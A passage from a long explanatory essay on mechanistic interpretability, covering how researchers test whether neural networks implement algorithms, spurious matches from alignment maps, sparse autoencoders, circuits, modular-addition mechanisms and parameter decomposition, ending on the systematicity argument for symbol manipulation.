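The theorem does not cover untrained models, since it assumes the network solves the task. The XOR example suggests why the maps worked anyway. Swapping values between different inputs can create combinations that no ordinary run produces, and the map can learn to do the task itself by sending these combinations to activations that happen to lead to the right name, even though the model cannot do the task.

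Researchers had already met this problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property on its own, so its success reveals little about what the network uses. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues call the corresponding problem for alignment maps the non-linear representation dilemma. A simple map may miss a variable that the network encodes in a complicated way, but a complex map may find variables that the network doesn't use.

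### Several algorithms in one network

A network can match more than one algorithm even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They looked for groups of units whose activations could stand for an algorithm's variables, without first rotating the activation space. They tested the procedures of network A ("at least one, but not both") and network B ("p alone, or q alone"). The network matched both perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to assign the variables to units.

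Starting from the network instead of the algorithm produced even more explanations. Deleting different sets of units and connections left 85 smaller networks that still computed XOR by themselves. On average, each had about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, for a total of over 45,000.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number from 8 to about 3,700 by the first method and from 38 to about 910,000 by the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once lowered these numbers, but only up to four functions.

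These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different units. A network might contain two copies of a variable, so both explanations could be correct. This objection doesn't apply to the match with both XOR procedures, because they have different intermediate values. The networks are also tiny, but in a larger one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

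In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could accept two explanations of it. Accepting both is harder when the question is which intermediate results the network computes.

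### Spurious pathways

Even a single, simple match can be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes matches that combine two unrelated directions in activation space. One direction distinguishes inputs by some property, and moving the activations along the other changes the output. An alignment map can join the two so that the property appears to control the output.

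Their main illustration is a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect what the model writes.

Suppose this unit, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Another unit, n, is −0.5 for both because both are singular, and the model writes "are" only when n is positive. A researcher who rotates the space by 45 degrees would work with scaled versions of g + n and n − g.

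| | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The swap makes the verb plural, as if the model followed a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. But g has no effect on the verb in an ordinary run. The intervention changed n because the rotation linked the two units.

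The researchers found the same pattern in a real model, Pythia-1b, by training maps for this nonsensical rule. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. These maps strongly affected the verb in many layers, while rotations alone had weaker effects. The researchers also proved that an invertible linear map can always create such a match if the two directions are not parallel, the first direction separates the two groups of inputs widely enough, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together along it. Rotations can do the same under stricter conditions.

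A second experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, which is whether to carry a 1 in addition. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, can add two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by computing this variable. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the carry in the first sum with the one from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found a variable that behaves this way, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one.

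Further tests suggested that this variable was spurious. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. By contrast, when the researchers trained a map for subject-verb agreement, the two corresponding directions lined up. Deleting the two dimensions the map had found for the carry lowered Llama's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That is slightly more than the drop from deleting random dimensions, but far less than one would expect if the model needed those two dimensions to carry. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

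### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply to the theorem is to forbid complicated maps. A good reason to prefer linear maps is that a unit adds up weighted activations from the previous layer, so it can easily read a quantity that lies along a direction in activation space. The strange coding in the XOR example would be much harder for a later layer to use. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. A complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, so its accuracy didn't show when the model learned anything.

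This reply assumes that networks encode their variables linearly, and some do not. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes which symbol occurred, and its size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. A test with rotations would miss these variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text, so the assumption is reasonable for those models but unproven.

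Allowing only linear maps also risks circularity, because finding linear variables this way cannot show that the network has no others. Linear maps can also produce false matches, as the carry experiment showed. On the Pythia task, their interchange-intervention accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. The restriction would not solve the problem of non-uniqueness either, since the XOR network matched two algorithms without any rotation. Limiting researchers to linear maps makes a match harder to obtain, and therefore better evidence, but it does not guarantee that the network uses the algorithm.

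### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

Another reply is to test the map on inputs it was not trained on. A map that works only by storing a separate adjustment for each combination, as in the XOR example, would fail on a new combination. Sutter and colleagues found this kind of failure in the Pythia experiments, where the flexible map had low accuracy on test sentences that contained only names absent from training.

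A test on held-out examples is much stronger evidence when those examples differ from the training examples. The matches with untrained networks passed such a test, but the held-out examples resembled the training examples. The spurious gender rule also worked on held-out sentences. A convincing test should change something about the inputs that would not matter if the network really used the algorithm.

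Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or applied only to a narrower task. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. These variables helped predict how the models would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

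This requirement addresses the worst cases of overfitting, but it cannot distinguish between algorithms that agree on every new input and every intervention. It also depends on what counts as the same task. A network might compare shapes in two steps but recognise familiar pairs of faces in one, in which case no single algorithm would correctly describe both.

### Implementation without explanation

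Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. They regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments, but still think that a minimal definition of implementation, with no restriction on alignment maps, is useful. A perfect match gives a researcher complete control over the network, at least in principle, because every change to the algorithm's variables corresponds to a change to the network that has the predicted result. They deny only that every such match is a good explanation.

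Their reason is that people usually want to explain the behaviour they have already observed and also predict what a network will do with new inputs, or after further training, on tasks whose boundaries may be vague. An algorithm helps with these predictions when the network encodes the algorithm's variables in a way that fits how the network works, so that new inputs lead to the right values. A map built to fit a fixed list of cases gives no reason to expect the right values for new inputs.

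This position is consistent, but it makes the word "implements" much less informative. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, we learn nothing by discovering that it implements a particular one. Richmond's two theories of colour vision would both be true of the brain, and scientists would have to compare them as explanations instead. For most purposes, then, the disagreement is about whether to restrict maps in the definition of implementation, as some would, or in the standards for explanation, as Geiger, Harding and Icard do.

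Richmond goes further and argues that scientists do not need a definition of computation. Engineers can model traffic with the equations of fluid dynamics without believing that traffic is a fluid. Similarly, a computational model can describe the causes of behaviour inside a brain whether or not the brain counts as a computer. This removes the worry about rocks, since nobody learns anything by modelling a rock as an adding machine. But two computational models of the same network can describe the causes of its behaviour differently, so researchers would still need a way to choose between them.

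### Judging the algorithm by what the network learns next

All these replies look for an algorithm in what a network does on individual runs. Morrison instead proposes a "learning aptitude" definition, on which a network implements an algorithm because of the number of steps it needs to learn other pairings of inputs and outputs. The idea comes from research on how people and machines learn a new task faster when they can reuse what they learned on an earlier one.

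The procedures 2x+2 and 2(x+1) illustrate the definition. Interchange interventions do not distinguish them without an extra rule for reading the variables. Morrison compares the numbers in a procedure to knobs that learning can turn. Suppose a network must learn 4x+2. If it currently computes 2x+2, only the first number has to change. If it computes 2(x+1), both have to change, because 4x+2 equals 4(x+½). If the network must instead learn 4x+4, which equals 4(x+1), both numbers have to change in 2x+2 but only the first in 2(x+1). A network that has memorised the outputs for 1, 2, 3 and 4 must change all four for either target.

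| New task | Changes from 2x+2 | Changes from 2(x+1) | Changes from a memorised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x+2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4x+4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Morrison trained two of his small networks, with layers of 1, 8, 4, 8 and 1 units, on 2x+2. They differed only in their initial weights. He then trained each network further on six new tasks. The first three, 4x+2, 8x+2 and 12x+2, keep the added 2. The last three, 4x+4, 8x+8 and 12x+12, keep the form "add one, then multiply". One network learned the first three tasks faster, and the other learned the last three faster. Morrison concludes that the first network does not implement 2(x+1) but might implement 2x+2, and that the reverse is true of the second.

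The two networks had already learned the same function, so the difficulty of the new tasks cannot by itself explain why the order was reversed. Their initial weights might still have affected learning speed for some other reason, such as making one layer easier to change than another. The experiment therefore shows a real difference between the networks, but treating it as a difference in algorithm depends on accepting the definition. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters) has since developed the approach for cognitive science, where algorithms are used to explain abilities such as planning and categorisation.

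Morrison acknowledges that the definition has some odd consequences but considers them less objectionable than they first appear. A network's algorithm depends on its learning rule. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one can adjust all of them while the other can adjust only those in its last layer. Their forward passes are the same, but they may learn new tasks at different speeds and so count as implementing different algorithms. The algorithm also depends on the training data. And the definition can't be applied to a chip that cannot learn, such as the four-bit adder, even though the adder clearly computes in steps.

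Learning speed might still be useful evidence about an algorithm, even if it does not define one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) offers some support. It compares networks that solve the same problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that uses remainders) in different ways. In one network, the solution is concentrated in a few neurons, and in the other it is spread over many. With one learning rule, the concentrated network needed an average of 580 rounds of training to learn subtraction, and the distributed one needed 1,496. The concentrated network was also faster with a different rule, needing 1,000 rounds while the distributed one needed 1,856.

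The same experiments show how learning speed can mislead. When the researchers removed neurons that the concentrated network hardly used, it lost about two thirds of its advantage at learning subtraction. Much of its speed therefore came from spare neurons that contributed almost nothing to the answers it already gave.

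## What parts have researchers found inside trained networks?

An interchange intervention can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, often starts from the network instead. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a process of reverse engineering in which researchers divide a network into parts, propose what each part does and then test the proposals. Dividing the network is difficult because the parts its designers built in may not be the ones that do recognisable jobs. Researchers have tried several kinds of part:

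| Candidate part | How researchers find it | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron (the usual name for a single hidden unit) | Record which inputs activate it most | One unit has one job |
| Attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) | Record which positions it takes information from | One head has one job |
| Feature (a property that activations encode, often as a direction) | Train a second network to rebuild the activations from a few directions at a time | Features are directions, and few are active at once |
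| Circuit (a subgraph that accounts for one behaviour) | Remove or replace parts and observe the behaviour | The rest of the network does not hide the effect |
| Parameter component (a piece of the weights) | Split the weights into pieces and check which pieces each input needs | Each input needs only a few pieces |

### Neurons and attention heads

Some neurons have a recognisable function. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a curve detector in a vision network, which responds to images that contain a curve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which changing the activations of such neurons changed the network's behaviour.

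Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Hu and colleagues add that how selectively a neuron responds can be a poor guide to how much it matters for the task.

Attention heads have similar problems. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model with a "previous-token head", which puts most of its attention, on average, on the token just before the current one. But several other heads in the same layer also pay substantial attention to that token, so this function is not confined to one head. Whole layers are too coarse to be the right parts, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, some representations may span several layers.

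### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the network's variables don't line up with its units, as with the two units whose activations were x + y and x − y. A rotation can separate x and y because there are as many units as variables.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose a network has to represent "cat", "contract" and "Tuesday" with two units. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. A later unit reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the products. ReLU then sets negative results to 0.

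| Present in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Cat" reading | "Contract" reading | "Tuesday" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and contract | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 has the same activation for contracts and Tuesdays, but each feature can still be read perfectly when it occurs alone. When two features occur together, their readings fall by half, and when all three occur, the readings fall to zero. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Most topics in text are sparse, since a typical sentence has nothing to do with cats, contracts or Tuesdays. Large networks also have much more room for features, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular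 directions than dimensions.

Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether networks literally use superposition or whether it is only a useful way to think about them. They note that researchers have mostly studied how networks store features in superposition, and much less how networks might compute with those features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks use superposition, sparse autoencoders can find all their features, but older statistical methods such as principal component analysis cannot, because these methods never return more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network with two layers. The first turns a list of activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are 0. The second multiplies each latent by a direction and adds the results to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards accurate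 rebuilding with few active latents. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would have three latents and turn the activations (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0).

Researchers then read the texts that activate each latent and try to identify what those texts have in common. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they could do this for models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Some latents match human concepts very well. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that indicated whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than a dataset's official labels did.

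The preference for few active latents can also distort the result. A larger autoencoder may replace a latent for cats with separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats, which researchers call feature splitting. In feature absorption, a latent for words that begin with "e" stops responding to "elephant" because a separate elephant latent already covers that word. Both changes make the description sparser, but they aren't evidence of how the network itself separates concepts. The latents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on text formatted as chat had one.

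### Are the features unique?

If sparse autoencoders reveal a network's real variables, different autoencoders should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the type that was then standard.

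The parts that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that some of them represented things the smaller one had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. Many latents were combinations of latents from a smaller autoencoder, so the larger autoencoder's latents were not all indivisible.

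Runs may disagree because some structure in a network has no preferred axes. Suppose the activations vary within a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with the directions x and y, and another might use those axes rotated by 45 degrees. None of the directions match, but both pairs describe the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this pattern in a large comparison across models, layers and types of autoencoder. The features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

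Two autoencoders therefore differ less about what matters in a network than the 30% figure suggests. But a single latent is still weak evidence that the network uses exactly that variable, because another run might have divided the same plane differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses. This ambiguity about variables arises before anyone proposes an algorithm, so it adds to the non-uniqueness of algorithms found in the XOR experiments.

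### Circuits

Circuit research tries to explain how features and heads work together by finding the smallest subgraph of a network that accounts for a behaviour, such as completing "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The nodes of the graph can be neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features. To test whether a part belongs in the circuit, researchers remove it or change it with an interchange intervention, and include it if the behaviour changes.

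Removing a part of a network shows that the part matters, but it can mislead researchers about what the part does. When someone removes an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. The measured effect therefore depends on both the head and how the rest of the network reacts. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts a finch's song immediately, but permanently damaging the region disrupts the song only temporarily. The sudden change also disturbs other regions, so it exaggerates what the silenced region contributes.

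Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part is thought to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. They also cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the neurons and heads that carry it out change.

### A worked example: addition on a circle

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation in small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71 with a modulus of 113. The ordinary sum is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

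In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair, but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it became almost perfect on those too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

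Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding these angles gives 390 degrees, one full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the two coordinates of a point on the circle. For 10 they are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1. Two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum, where A and B are the angles of the two numbers:

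cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, where 1 belongs. The network must then choose an answer, so it gives each possible answer a score. If C is the angle of a possible answer, the score is:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The right answer always scores 1, but its neighbours come close. Using more than one circle solves this problem. On another circle, each number might be 150 degrees further round than the last, which puts neighbours far apart. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a much clearer lead:

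| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Circle with 30-degree steps | Circle with 150-degree steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With a modulus of 113, consecutive numbers on the simplest circle are only about 3 degrees apart. The network relied on five circles with larger steps between consecutive numbers.

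The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found directions in the hidden layer that correspond to the cosine and sine of the sum on each of the five circles. The formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation along these directions, and for 95% of the variation in the final scores. When the researchers removed the five circles, the network did no better than guessing, but removing all the other circles slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with those from the formula reduced the error on new pairs.

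The network therefore has meaningful steps between its individual arithmetic operations and the task as a whole. These steps differ from those of column addition, and their intermediate values are graded, so the values are not digits in Piccinini's sense.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn the same function without following this procedure exactly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's procedure the clock. The clock has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, and a transformer's attention operation can help with this. They also trained a transformer with constant attention, which mixes information from its two inputs in fixed proportions. This network still learned to add with a modulus of 59, and its representations of the numbers also lay on circles.

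They proposed that this network uses a procedure they called the pizza, which averages the two points. On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so their average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15 degrees. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their average, (−0.93, −0.25), lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. The average of every pair that adds up to 1 is on this line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. Finding the answer is like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the average.

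Opposite directions must count as the same, which requires an absolute value. ReLU units can easily provide one, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is x without its sign. The resulting score is:

|cos((A − B) / 2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The pizza procedure's score for an answer is the clock procedure's score multiplied by a number that depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. The right answer always scores 1 under the clock procedure, but under the pizza procedure it scores 0.97 for 6 + 7 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, the two points are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0.

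Combining circles reduces this weakness, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 33%, compared with 91% for three circles. They also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel. Small changes to a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one procedure to the other.

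With a single circle left in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%, so the wrong formula can fit fairly well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* shows this more clearly with artificial data. The clock formula's terms explain 81% of the variation in scores generated entirely by the pizza formula, and vice versa. A better test is whether adding the pizza terms explains variation that the clock terms do not. Adding them explained another 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza data but at most 0.12 points for the paper's own trained networks, whose scores therefore fit the clock.

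### What followed the 2023 results

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both. Each circle in a trained network similarly favours a set of answers, and combining a few circles makes one answer stand out clearly. These sets are approximate, so the method works even when the modulus is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. As the theory predicted, the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

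Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that networks trained in the usual ways do not learn the clock. They grouped all the neurons for one circle and examined the sums entering those neurons. In hundreds of networks, including the original clock and pizza models, the standard and constant-attention designs both produced a filled disc, as averaging two points would. Both also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the pizza.

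Part of this dispute depends on the level of description. All sides agree that the networks put numbers on circles and combine evidence from several of them, but they disagree about how the two points on each circle become a score. Their evidence also comes from different parts of the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues based much of their case on the sums entering the hidden units, while the test in *Grokking Can Be Steered* used the final scores. A network could begin by averaging points and still produce scores that look like a clock's, so the newer result does not fully restore the original clock explanation.

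The evidence for the circles themselves remains good. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how random starting weights determine which circles a network learns. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their modular sum. Its attention layer contains the sines and cosines of each number, and the next layer contains the products that the trigonometric identities require.

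Language models may use a related method for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles while moving forward. The forward movement can represent the size of a number, and a turn that repeats every ten numbers would represent its last digit. They propose that the models combine the helices of two numbers using the clock procedure, and support this by intervening on the activations.

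Adding last digits by rotation does not require a separate variable for carrying a 1. This might help explain why Sutter and colleagues found only a spurious carry variable in Llama, but nobody has shown that the two results are connected. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that other researchers have found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that treat a three-digit number as one token. The complete explanation of a small network is therefore a good hypothesis about large ones, though the details are still disputed.

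### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders describe a network's activations, but the weights are what turn one set of activations into the next. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into meaningful pieces. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs and these weights:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| To output 2 | 1 | 2 |

We can write these weights as the sum of two simpler pieces. The first adds the inputs and sends 1.5 times the result to both outputs. The second subtracts input 2 from input 1, adds half of the difference to output 1 and subtracts the same amount from output 2. If both inputs are 1, the difference is 0, so removing the second piece doesn't change the outputs. If they are 1 and −1, the sum is 0, so only the second piece is needed. Every weight combines both pieces. For example, the weight of 2 from input 1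 to output 1 is 1.5 from the first piece plus 0.5 from the second.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces of this kind, which they call subcomponents. They searched for subcomponents that add up to almost exactly the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. They also trained a separate network to estimate how important each subcomponent is for each token.

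The method also requires that the subcomponents it marks as unimportant can be removed in any combination with little effect on the model's outputs. Without this rule, it could create a separate subcomponent for every training text and mark only that one as important. Those subcomponents would reproduce the outputs perfectly without explaining how the model works. To enforce the rule, the researchers removed unimportant subcomponents at random and also searched for the combinations whose removal changed the outputs most.

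The researchers gave the method 38,912 subcomponents across the 24 weight matrices in the model's layers, and it used 9,972. Processing a token took an average of 205 of these, or about 2%. Many had a clear role. For example, one responds to the word "it", and another to words such as "there" that often come before a form of "to be". Two subcomponents produce much of one layer's attention to recent tokens, across several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced this attention, which supports the idea that the head was the wrong unit for this behaviour.

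The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). In transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew almost in line with the number available.

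To test their understanding, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete text emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They had also chosen the task because it seemed to involve only a few subcomponents.

### How much do these analyses explain?

Researchers can judge a decomposition by running the model with only the parts the decomposition identifies. Bushnaq and colleagues did this and measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token. They also reported how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the same loss.

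| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These percentages do not measure how much of the model's behaviour is explained. Models improve very slowly late in training, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a lot of lost training. The 12% figure reflects a loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71, at which the model still gives the correct token about 79% as much probability as the original did, on a geometric average. The 82% is also less impressive than it looks, because using all the subcomponents almost restores the original weights without identifying which of them matter for any given input.

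Figures like these are rare for large models. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other work that reported the training measure, a 2024 experiment on GPT-4. The researchers replaced the activations at one point in the model with a version rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The altered model performed about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Sharkey and colleagues were still using this result in 2025 to show that autoencoders lose too much information. Analyses of particular abilities, such as Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition, cannot supply the missing figures because they do not measure how much of a whole model they cover.

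The 2026 decomposition covers less than half of its model's weights, because it leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and final activations into scores for the next token. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the explanation of the covered weights is incomplete. A short search for damaging combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents found some that changed the model's output moderately, and a longer search found some that changed it drastically, so some of these subcomponents must matter in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much of this sensitivity a good explanation should tolerate, since combinations found by a long search may never come up in practice.

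The researchers also have not yet explained how the subcomponents work together. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not how a neuron combines several influences. For example, a diagram might show that two subcomponents both make the word "her" more likely without showing whether the model needs both or either one is enough.

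## What would make a neural network a symbol manipulator?

A network can have meaningful intermediate steps without manipulating structured symbols. The network that adds by rotation computes the cosine and sine of a sum, but it never combines parts into an expression, as words are combined into a sentence. A network can also use symbols in the minimal sense, processing discrete tokens according to their types, without combining them. People who ask whether minds or networks manipulate symbols usually mean classical computation, a stronger sense in which symbols combine into expressions and the system responds to how the parts fit together.

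### The systematicity argument

The best-known argument that the mind works this way comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988). Jerry Fodor was a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn was the psychologist who proposed the complexity test for primitive operations. Their argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
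2. The best explanation is that the mental representations behind these two thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements. Mental representations therefore have constituent structure.
3. The parts can explain how people think only if they affect what happens next. Mental processes must therefore be sensitive to the structure of the representations.
4. Connectionist networks have neither property, because the only basic relation between their nodes is that some excite or inhibit others.
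5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level where its states represent things, although a network of neurons might implement a classical mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could learn from the book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have gaps like this in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, where someone can know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn expect most animals to be systematic in the same way. They would bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

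An older argument started from productivity, the idea that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Some connectionists rejected this premise because in practice people quickly get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it concerns short, ordinary thoughts.

*Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the claim that thought is systematic against philosophers who deny it. The argument's second step is more vulnerable because it relies on there being no better explanation. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, objects to this kind of reasoning because even if one type of network cannot explain an ability, another type of non-classical system might. The argument therefore does not prove that the mind is classical. But its second and third steps still provide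 two conditions for being a classical symbol manipulator, which researchers can apply to artificial networks as well as brains.

### Constituents and the processes that use them

A classical system builds complex representations from simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Its processes respond to the form of these representations. For example, a rule that infers "P" from "P and Q" works whether P is a single sentence or a longer expression such as "A or B or C".

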